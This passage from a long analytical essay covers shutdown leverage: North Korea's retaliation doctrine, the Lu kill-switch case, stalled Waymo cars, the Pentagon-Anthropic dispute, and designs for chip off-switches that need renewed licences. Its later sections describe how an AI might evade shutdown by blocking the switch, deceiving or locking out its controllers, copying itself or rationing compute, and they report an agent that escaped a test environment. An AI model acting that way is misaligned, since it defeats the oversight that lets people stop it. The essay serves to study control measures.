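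Iran's experience can't show whether a nuclear threat would have protected Khamenei. Air defences intercepted most of Iran's missiles and drones, and by 1 March the attacks had killed at least ten people in Israel. A government might accept that risk and still refuse to accept even a small chance of losing a city. The case also doesn't show how officers would behave with nuclear weapons, since someone willing to fire drones at a port might refuse to start a nuclear war. And because Iran was under heavy bombardment, its forces would almost certainly have fired back even if Khamenei had survived.

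Kim may still have drawn a lesson from it. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea quoted by The News International, called Iran "the wake-up call" and thought the North's leaders must be terrified. That fear would give Kim a stronger reason to publicise his promise, and perhaps to prepare someone to carry it out.

### Medvedev's reminder

Russian officials rarely mention their own system, the Dead Hand, as a threat. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, did so on 31 July 2025 during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Trump had set Russia a deadline for ending its war in Ukraine and told Medvedev to watch his words. Medvedev replied that Trump should remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be.

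The next day, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev meant it. He didn't say whether they carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power, and the public couldn't check whether they had moved. The Kremlin's spokesman played the matter down, pointing out that American submarines were always on duty.

Medvedev's remark met few of the conditions for coercion. He did not connect the Dead Hand to anything the United States might do or tell Trump how to avoid retaliation. Nobody had threatened to kill Russia's leaders, the danger the system exists to counter. If the remark had any effect, it made Trump display a force that could also retaliate after a surprise attack. One exchange of insults is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reminder of automatic retaliation can invite a show of strength instead of caution.

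### Should the United States build one?

In 2019 two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated retaliation system of its own. O'Brien (2019) summarises their argument in *Whither Skynet?* in order to criticise it. They argued that new Russian weapons could reach the United States in ways that put more strain on its command system. A sneak attack might then kill the country's leaders and destroy its land-based missiles and bombers before anyone could order retaliation. In their view, an automated system would guarantee the order, so Russia would have no reason to attempt the attack.

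O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argued that the new weapons had changed little. Russia's Avangard glider follows an unpredictable path, but on a long flight it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, which gives a president more time to escape or respond. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but would have trouble reaching Washington and could not reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of the command that directs American nuclear forces. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could hit the capital with little warning, but the Soviet Union could have done the same with dozens of submarines. American missile submarines at sea would survive any of these attacks.

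He also argued that an automated system would have the wrong information when it mattered most. Lowther and McGiffin had cited a computer's success at the board game Go, but both players in Go can see every piece. Before a war, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and once the war began it would attack the sensors and the networks connecting them. If a machine treated lost data as a sign of attack, a technical failure could start a war. Designers could make it tolerate such losses, but an enemy could then exploit that tolerance, and the machine would be no better than the people it replaced.

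AI has advanced a great deal since 2019, so O'Brien's doubts about whether it could cope with ambiguous information now carry less weight. His point about sensors holds up better, because even a very capable system can't recover a reading from a satellite that an enemy has destroyed. An enemy who knows how the system makes decisions also has a reason to study what would mislead it.

O'Brien didn't object to AI in intelligence work. In 1962, American agencies had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later in Cuba, but analysts didn't connect them until after the missile crisis. A system that connected such evidence quickly could make leaders less likely to blunder into war. To help command survive an attack, he preferred mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft and British-style letters on submarines.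 These measures address the same fear without letting a coding error start a nuclear war, so automatic retaliation is hard to justify unless they prove inadequate.

### Four threats to a leader's life

A promise to retaliate works best against a foreign government that would be safe if it left Kim alone. 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) puts his arsenal at roughly 60 to 100 weapons, so retaliation could be catastrophic even if most of the missiles failed. During the tensions of 2017, the Trump administration privately reviewed plans to kill North Korea's leaders. A president weighing such a strike today would have to consider whether surviving officers would retaliate.

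The promise deters much less if the attacker thinks Kim is about to use his weapons anyway. Lee (2026), in *What Everyone is Missing About North Korea's Reunification Strategy*, describes the threat as an attempt to paralyse Washington and Seoul. Lee, an escapee from North Korea's elite, wants Seoul to announce that it will target whoever holds the authority to launch, possibly before a strike. If Seoul and Pyongyang both meant what they said, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

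A domestic plotter may have little to fear from the clause, because a coup is not an attack by hostile forces. People close enough to kill Kim may also belong to the organisation that would carry out the retaliation, or know how to delay its messages. The clause might still deter them, but only because they would fear that loyal officers might mistake the coup for a foreign attack, fire at Seoul and bring an American response down on everyone in Pyongyang. A successful plotter could even blame foreigners for the murder and use the clause as an excuse to launch.

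The promise would not protect Kim from an accidental plane crash, but it could turn the crash into a war. Officers might suspect sabotage, and foreign governments would have only a short time to persuade them otherwise. The risk would be greatest during a crisis, when officers would most expect an attack and might be least willing to trust a denial from Washington.

A natural death poses a similar problem if it is sudden. If Kim died after a long illness, his officials would have time to tell the nuclear forces and cancel any order he had prepared. Britain cancels such orders by destroying the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office. North Korea would have to cancel Kim's without a publicly named successor, perhaps while several people were claiming to be in charge. Whoever took over would also need to convince the officers that his orders replaced Kim's.

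### When everyone needs the leader alive

What triggers the retaliation determines whether other people's safety depends on Kim's survival. If his officers would fire only after confirming a foreign attack, South Korea could avoid retaliation by not attacking. But if they would fire whenever he died or disappeared, his death from a heart attack could lead to a nuclear strike on South Korea even though it had not attacked him.

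The wider trigger can even weaken the deterrent, as false activations would with Kahn's machine. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that South Korea would kill Kim if it feared no retaliation, and a 2% chance that he would die of something else. If every death led to a launch, restraint would reduce South Korea's annual risk of a nuclear strike from about 3% to 2%. If it left him alone for 20 years, it would still face about a one in three chance of a strike. That would give it a strong reason to look for a way to destroy the system.

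Until it found one, Seoul would have to help keep Kim alive. If South Korean intelligence learned that his generals were planning to overthrow him, Seoul might have to warn him, however much it wanted him gone. It might send him doctors, or refuse to help a popular uprising. Kim would not need to issue a new threat to get any of this if Seoul believed that his death would lead to a launch and that nobody else could call it off.

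The published law is narrower, because it requires a hostile attack. But outsiders don't know what plan Kim has approved or how his officers would interpret his silence. He has some reason to keep this unclear, since a general who suspects that the real trigger is wider than the published one may be less willing to attempt a coup. South Koreans would then bear part of the risk of protecting Kim from his own generals.

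## When does switching a system off give someone power over others?

Kim's promise rests on nuclear weapons, but a login check can be enough to make others depend on one person. Davis Lu, a software developer, did this to his employer in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes code that checked whether Lu's account was still active in the company's user directory and would lock out everyone else if it was disabled. Lu named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

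Lu joined the company in 2007 and began sabotaging its systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. The Justice Department doesn't name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) cites a local news site that identified it as Eaton. On 9 September 2019, the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop back. The code ran automatically and affected thousands of users around the world. Lu had also written loops that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profile files. The sabotage cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. In March 2025, a jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers, and that August he was sentenced to four years in prison and three years of supervised release.

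Lu was the controller, his active account was the presence signal, and the loss response was to lock everyone out. The account was a crude test of his presence, because the code would have responded the same way whether it was disabled because he had resigned, because he had died or because an administrator had made a typing error.

The Justice Department mentions no demand by Lu. The company apparently didn't know about the code when it put him on leave, so the code could not have influenced that decision, and what he did was sabotage rather than coercion. If he had told his manager about the code first, the company would have had a reason to leave his user account active, at least until its engineers found and removed the code. He could have used that time to ask for his old job back, while threatening only to stop people from logging in.

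### Cars that waited for an answer

A stop can also hurt people without anyone intending it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile phone networks. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) treated the incident as a warning about what happens when such cars lose contact with the people who help them remotely.

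Waymo's cars don't need a person's permission to keep driving. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. In an explanation quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. Requests backed up, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

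By Waymo's own account, dependence on remote human help caused part of the trouble. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the problems began. The failed phone networks may also have cut some cars off from help, but these accounts don't show how many cars were waiting in the queue and how many had no connection.

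Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day the cars send five a minute, and nobody waits. In a blackout they send 30, so the queue grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait half an hour for a reply. A system that relies on human approval can therefore stop even though its controllers are alive, willing and in contact, because one event has made every machine need help at the same time.

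The stalled cars then made it harder to clear the streets. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo later announced an update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

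The outage showed that an attack on the city's electricity might also fill its streets with stationary cars, though nobody used the stalled cars to demand anything. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. The same proof would be useful in preparing for a deliberate attack.

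### Suspicion about a chip

Investigators could read Lu's code and see what triggered it, but people who buy complicated hardware from a foreign company may have to worry about a switch that nobody has found.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking features, and claimed that experts in the American AI industry had revealed that Nvidia's "remote shutdown" technology was already mature.

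Even if those experts existed and were right, a company can know how to build a remote switch without putting one in a particular chip. Nobody has publicly shown an H20 shutting down on a remote command.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that chips should never have them. A kill switch creates a single point of failure, because a hacker who learned to use it could disable every chip that had one. Nvidia's example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in it that would have allowed tampering. Nvidia also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

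Nvidia's denial is weak evidence, since admitting to a switch would probably have ended its sales in China. The company also had an interest in discouraging American politicians from requiring one. But its argument doesn't depend on its honesty, and is stronger because its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and games consoles. Someone who switched off a whole model of chip could stop slot machines, but also medical scanners in the middle of an examination. The harm would depend on where customers had installed the chips, which the switch's designers could not know in advance.

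Nvidia accepts optional software that lets users disable their own devices, such as a remote wipe for a lost phone. It mainly objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Even if a chip openly required a renewed licence to keep running, whoever issued the licences would still be a single point of failure.

Suspicion alone can change how a buyer behaves. If a hospital thinks there is a one in ten chance that a foreign government can turn off its chips, it has some reason to buy different ones or to avoid annoying that government. Nvidia wanted to convince China that its chips had no off switch, which is hard because outsiders can't inspect everything that matters. A state that wants its rivals to believe it has a doomsday machine faces the same problem.

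### What could Anthropic switch off?

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic tested similar suspicions in court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic would not drop its two prohibitions. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that he would exclude the company from the military's supply chain, and wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech".

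The government told a court in March that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or change how the technology behaved before or during a military operation if the company felt its limits were being crossed. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes the filing. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said on 17 March that its leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off.

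Part of his evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding.

Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared. In its filing, which Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarises, the company denied having any "kill switch" or any way to see how the Pentagon used a model after deployment. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter Claude once it was running on government systems, according to S&P Global.

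The fullest account of the evidence is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic supplies a finished model, which the Pentagon or a contractor runs. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't see military users' questions, alter the deployed model or turn it off. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. Lin wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems.

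The government's argument changed during the case. A week after warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off, Michael made a second statement that discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government was arguing that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin found no basis for expecting sabotage, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and set the exclusion aside.

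On 25 September, a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), ruled two to one for the Pentagon, upholding a separate exclusion under a different law. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that, at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested forgetting about "the kill switch in real time" and looking at the model's unpredictability instead. In his majority opinion, which Bot Mutiny quotes, Katsas answered Anthropic's denial by noting that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

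The majority read the 2018 law as covering any supplier who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its opinions. Katsas pointed out, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

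The two courts disagreed about the government's motive but not about the scope of the statute Lin applied. The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law and, Bot Mutiny reports, had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. Neither decision depended on a live switch. The record does establish that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could make it refuse some tasks. This had already happened by accident in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model and it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The suspicion that the company would deliberately sabotage a military model was based on a contract dispute, critical public statements and one executive's questions.

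A supplier that can only withhold the next version of a model has little leverage over its users. The current version keeps working and goes out of date slowly, so users have time to look for a replacement. Customers who reach a model through the supplier's own servers are much more exposed, because the supplier can close their accounts in an afternoon. A supplier's power to stop a system therefore depends on where the system runs, and the same company may have that power over one customer but not another.

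### Putting a price on a stop

A rough formula for hostage value is

hostage value = (1 − *b*) × *c* × *T*

where *b* is the share of the service that substitutes can cover, *c* is the daily loss if nothing covers it, and *T* is the number of days needed to restore it.

Suppose a port uses an AI system to schedule its ships and cranes. Without any scheduling, the port and its customers would lose $40 million a day. Staff with telephones and spreadsheets could do a quarter of the work, and a new system would take ten days to install. The hostage value is 0.75 × $40 million × 10, or $300 million.

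*T* is the number of days people spend without the service, which may be much longer or shorter than the original fault. In Richmond, the water plant lost power for 80 minutes, but restoring normal production took days. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but if its copy of Claude keeps working until a replacement is ready, *T* is close to zero.

The $300 million is a rough upper limit on what someone could extract by threatening a single stop. If refusing would certainly cause the stop and paying would certainly prevent it, the port would lose less by paying anything below that amount. Real threats are less certain. If the port thinks refusing would leave a 20% chance of a stop, its expected loss from refusing is $60 million. If paying would still leave a 5% chance, it removes only 15 percentage points of risk, which is worth $45 million. The port might also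 call the police, as Lu's employer could have done, or refuse on principle to deter others.

A controller's leverage also shrinks during a stop if the victim can start work on a replacement without the controller's cooperation. The port loses $30 million a day while its engineers install a replacement. After six days they need only four more, so giving in would save the port at most $120 million, and that amount falls each day the controller holds out for a better offer. If only the controller knows how the cranes work, the controller has about as much leverage on day six as on day one.

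An early warning can have the same effect. If the controller threatens a stop a month ahead, the port can install most of the new system before the stop begins, which reduces *T*. Someone who wants to use a stop to coerce others therefore has a reason to give little warning.

*b* is also easy to overestimate. Waymo's remote workers could cover for the cars' uncertainty at an occasional dark junction, but not at thousands in one day. Substitutes often fail like this because everyone needs them at once. An organisation also may not know what it depends on until it has to do without it. Three days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

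The formula treats every day of a stop as equally bad. A factory with a week's supply of parts might lose nothing for seven days and then have to close, while a newspaper could lose most of its sales on the first morning. Some losses also continue after the service returns, because customers have gone elsewhere or spoiled food can't be recovered. An analyst could add up a separate estimate for each day, but would still need to know the total that substitutes could cover.

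Deaths are a more serious omission. Suppose a hospital's AI system has a *b* of 0.5, a *c* of $2 million and a *T* of three days, which gives a hostage value of $3 million. If four patients would probably die during the stop, the hospital might pay far more than $3 million to prevent the stop, so the figure would no longer be an upper limit. Adding a price for each life would raise the figure but hide why the threat worked, so it is better to report expected deaths separately, beside the money.

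The total loss also doesn't show who would suffer. A loss of $300 million spread across large insurers could mean a bad quarter, while a tenth of that could ruin a town's small haulage firms. The person who decides whether to give in may bear none of the loss, or may face an election next month in which every voter affected by the shutdown can take part. A threat can therefore work very well against a mayor even when the total loss is modest.

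A controller who can stop the system again next year can repeat the threat. The $300 million covers one stop, and if the port pays once, the controller knows it is willing to pay.

### Hostages that both sides accept

Although hostage value has so far seemed like something to minimize, the American economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that hostages can also make cooperation possible. He was writing about business contracts, in which a "hostage" is anything valuable that one side would lose by breaking the deal.

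A manufacturer might be able to make a part for one customer for $10 with general-purpose machines, or for $7 with specialised ones. The $7 consists of $3 for the machines, which have no other use, and $4 for materials and labour. If the customer cancels, the manufacturer saves the $4 but can't recover the $3. So it may refuse to buy the specialised machines, and the customer then pays $10.

The customer can solve this by agreeing to forfeit $3 for each part it cancels. It benefits from giving the manufacturer this way to hurt it, because the manufacturer is now protected and can sell at $7. Taking a part costs the customer $7 and cancelling costs $3, so it will cancel only if the part is worth less than $4 to it. Those are exactly the cases where cancelling makes sense for the two of them together, since making the part uses $4 of materials and labour.

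Something similar could happen with an AI supplier. A hospital that wants a system built around its own records may have to convince the supplier that the hospital won't leave after a year. The supplier may have to convince the hospital that it won't double the price once the staff have forgotten how to work without the system. If each would lose heavily by ending the deal, both can invest in the relationship. A rule against any dependence would prevent deals like this as well as the threats.

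Williamson also saw that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it. The manufacturer might provoke the customer into cancelling, perhaps by delivering bad parts, and keep the $3. The best hostage is therefore one that the giver values highly but the holder does not. Williamson's example is a king who must send one of two daughters he loves equally as a hostage. He should send the plainer one, because her captor will be less inclined to keep her.

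By that standard, an AI shutdown looks like a good hostage. Stopping a port's cranes earns the controller nothing, so the controller isn't tempted to stop them and keep them stopped. But the controller can still demand payment for leaving the port alone, and can make that threat easily if the shutdown would cost them little.

Williamson's other remedy was to leave each side exposed to the other. He discussed Canadian oil companies that supplied one another with petrol in different parts of the country. Each relied on a rival to supply some of its customers, so a company that cut off a rival in one region could expect to lose its own supplies in another.

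Suppose the supplier threatens to stop the AI system that runs the port's cranes unless the port pays $50 million. Stopping it would lose the supplier $5 million in fees. Once the port has refused, carrying out the threat brings the supplier no direct benefit, but $5 million is a small price for showing its other customers that it carries out its threats. Now suppose the port authority also controls the only power line to the supplier's data centre and could do $280 million of damage by cutting it. Stopping the system could then cost the supplier $285 million, so the port has much less reason to believe the threat.

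Mutual exposure works only if each side could lose an amount that matters to it. If the port could do only $10 million of damage in return, the supplier would still have most of its advantage. The port must also be able to respond after the supplier has acted. If the port controlled the power line through the supplier's AI system, the supplier could stop the cranes and prevent the port from responding with a single command, which would give it a reason to act first. Finally, the port must know who is responsible, which is harder when a stop looks like a software fault.

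The Pentagon and Anthropic both stood to lose from a break, though unequally. The Pentagon wanted six more months of service, but Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. Anthropic told Lin's court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars in total in 2026. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. On this evidence, Anthropic had more to lose, even though the government accused it of holding the government hostage. Anthropic still refused the terms and the government still went ahead, so the prospect of losses may not make either side give in.

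Two sides that can each shut the other down may also do so by mistake. If a faulty payment system cut off the AI, the port could cut off the supplier's power before anyone found the error, and both would suffer. Williamson's customer risked its own $3 in exchange for a cheaper part, but in a quarrel between the port and its supplier, much of the $300 million would come from shippers and shopkeepers who had signed nothing and could not stop it.

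## How could AI be made to stop when its controllers are gone?

The supplier that threatened to stop the port's cranes had a kill switch, which does nothing until someone uses it. Under a shutdown dependency, the cranes would have run only while the supplier kept authorising them, so they would have stopped if it went bankrupt, lost its network connection or did nothing. A broken kill switch usually leaves the AI running, while a broken dependency usually turns it off.

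To use a kill switch, people have to notice the danger, agree to act and get a command through to the machines. If they had an 80% chance of noticing in time, an 80% chance of agreeing and a 90% chance of getting the command through, the switch would work only about 58% of the time. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown could interfere with any of these steps.

An AI system could be made to depend on authorisation that humans must keep renewing. If the system locked its controllers out, or a war killed them, the last authorisation would run out and the system would stop, even if nobody had detected the danger or survived it.

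This argument applies only when the controllers are gone. A dependency can't replace monitoring, because controllers who haven't noticed anything wrong will keep authorising the system, and controllers whom the AI has deceived or threatened may do so too.

### Copies that don't obey

The main objection to a dependency is that it stops only the hardware that contains it and the copies of the AI running on that hardware. Critics say it would be useful only if people could also prevent the AI from copying itself elsewhere or persuading someone to copy it, and that anyone who could guarantee this would already have solved most of the problem.

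Supporters reply that they want to stop earlier, less capable AI systems, which may not be able to hide everything they do or move to other machines unnoticed. They don't expect to hold a superintelligent system this way. In one simple version, a mechanical timer would cut the power to a cluster of chips unless a person reset it every week.

The critics are right about any model that its developer has published, because thousands of people may have copies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists among its open questions how far AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible. But a dependency could still help in the many cases where a model can copy itself but hasn't spread everywhere. An escaped copy on a few hijacked computers could do real damage, though much less than the same model running on 100,000 chips.

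Switching off most of a model's chips usually would not make it less intelligent, although some supporters claim it would do so immediately. The company would have to run fewer copies or run them more slowly, but each copy could still solve the same problems.

A dead man's switch may also be politically easier to introduce than other safety rules, because developers who are confident in their systems don't expect it to go off. The same reasoning could apply to a legal trigger. AI companies would probably refuse to pause every year for an audit, but they might agree now that any company that has a serious incident from a fixed list must halt and let auditors in. This seems plausible for a legal trigger, which requires nothing of a company until an incident happens. It is harder to persuade companies to accept a technical dependency, because they have to renew the authorisation every day and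 risk an outage each time.

### A licence that runs out

A cloud provider can stop serving a customer by closing the account, but that doesn't help if someone has stolen the chips or smuggled them abroad. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building a dead man's switch into the chip itself, so that the chip stops working unless its authorization is renewed. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

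1. A small circuit on the chip, which Petrie calls a security block, generates a long random number. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser.
2. If the authoriser wants the chip to keep working, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so taking the chip apart doesn't help anyone forge a licence.
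4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance, a counter that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the counter by one.
6. The owner renews the licence by sending a new random number. If no valid licence arrives before the counter reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

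The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number would match an earlier one is about one in 10<sup>25</sup>.

Each chip would have thousands of these blocks, each controlling something the chip can't work without. In most computer security, an attacker has to succeed only once, but here the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the space on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

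Because the counter measures work rather than time, an allowance that lasts a day at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of the speed. An AI system that had lost its controllers might therefore be able to ration what was left. The reset to zero is also a drawback after a regional power cut, because every chip in the area would need a new licence before it could do anything, and the requests could pile up as they did for Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

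Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection or, if necessary, carry the licences to the data centre on a storage device. If chips topped up to a seven-day allowance every day, the authoriser could be offline for almost six days without anyone losing service. But an AI that had got rid of the authoriser could also run for six or seven days, or longer if it slowed down. With a one-day allowance, the AI would have at most a day of full-speed work, but a day-long outage would stop every chip. The authoriser would also have to limit how much allowance an owner could collect in advance.

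The secret key is the weak point, because someone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. The public key is part of the circuit, so the authoriser couldn't switch to a new secret key. Restoring the service would require making and installing new chips, which could extend a stop from days to years. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key.

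### What exists and what doesn't

Nobody has built Petrie's off-switch design into a chip. Engineers already have compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers, so building it wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough. But chip designers would have to agree to include the off-switch blocks, and buyers would have to trust that the blocks do nothing else. A flaw in a block could also stop a chip that had a valid licence.

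Petrie's earlier proposal, "offline licensing", would have used firmware (the basic software built into a device) and security hardware that chips already contain. It would be quicker to introduce, but a skilled attacker might defeat it by breaking a single component. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a secure processor beside each AI chip that would check whether the chip's work complied with agreed rules, which could be much more specific than "run" or "stop". Petrie would like to make his newer design similarly specific, so that a licence could cover only certain models or tasks. Such specific rules and licences would reduce the harm to people using the same chips for something else.

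A chip could also slow down instead of stopping, which is the subject of *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). A chip running at a tenth of its normal speed might still control a water pump, but training a large model on such chips would take ten times as long. A slowdown would be much less useful against an AI that could do damage with very little computing.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce rules on AI chips, cloud companies can already suspend customers' accounts and limit their access to chips, but enforcement built into hardware "remains largely theoretical".

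Even if manufacturers adopted off-switches tomorrow, the older chips would remain. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide only an eighth of the total after 30 months. But apart from those that had worn out, they would still provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips do today. A rogue copy of an AI could run on these older chips even if most others were locked.

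### Chip, building, service or agent

A dependency could also be built into a data centre, the service through which customers use a model, or the permissions of a single AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision). The speeds below are rough estimates, measured from when the authorisation expires or someone withdraws it.

| Place | Speed | What it would miss | Who else would lose service |
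|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Immediate once the allowance runs out, but that may take days | Chips without the mechanism | Everyone using the chip, for any purpose |
| Data centre | Seconds to cut the power, longer for an orderly stop | Copies running elsewhere | All the building's customers |
| Model service | Seconds to minutes | Stolen or published copies of the model | All customers of that model |
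| Single agent | Seconds | Other agents, and programs the agent has started elsewhere | Usually one customer |

The stops that would be hardest for an AI to escape would also hurt the most bystanders. An expired chip licence would stop an AI that is breaking into a bank, but it would also stop one that is helping a doctor read a scan, because the two uses are hard to distinguish at the level of the chip. Stopping only one agent would spare the doctor but leave the underlying model available to every other agent.

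A data centre's operator can in principle stop everything inside it and can see which customers are using which machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that customers can move to a provider in a country with weaker rules, and that a cloud provider has no control over computers its customers own. A company that runs an agent on somebody else's model has even less control. It can take away the agent's passwords and disconnect the agent from the company's own systems, but only the supplier can stop the model (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*).

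American lawmakers have also considered controlling individual AI agents. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying agents, monitoring them and letting people grant or withdraw their access. If each grant expired after a few minutes unless a person renewed it, an agent would stop when no one was left to do so, and a mistaken stop would usually affect only one customer's task.

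A designer could combine short authorisations for agents with longer licences for chips. An agent that lost its controller would then stop within minutes, while the chips would keep working for everyone else. The chip licence would matter only if the agent got round the first stop, and the agent might then run for several days before the licence expired.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a security test had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of its becoming law. Large AI companies would have to keep the ability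 to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down.

The bill applies to a system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The secretary of homeland security could order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One type is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill sets no minimum harm for the second type, so the secretary would have a good deal of discretion. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

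A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives customers no such rights, and it doesn't say when an order expires. A hospital that relied on the model would therefore depend on the company to appeal or the secretary to lift the order.

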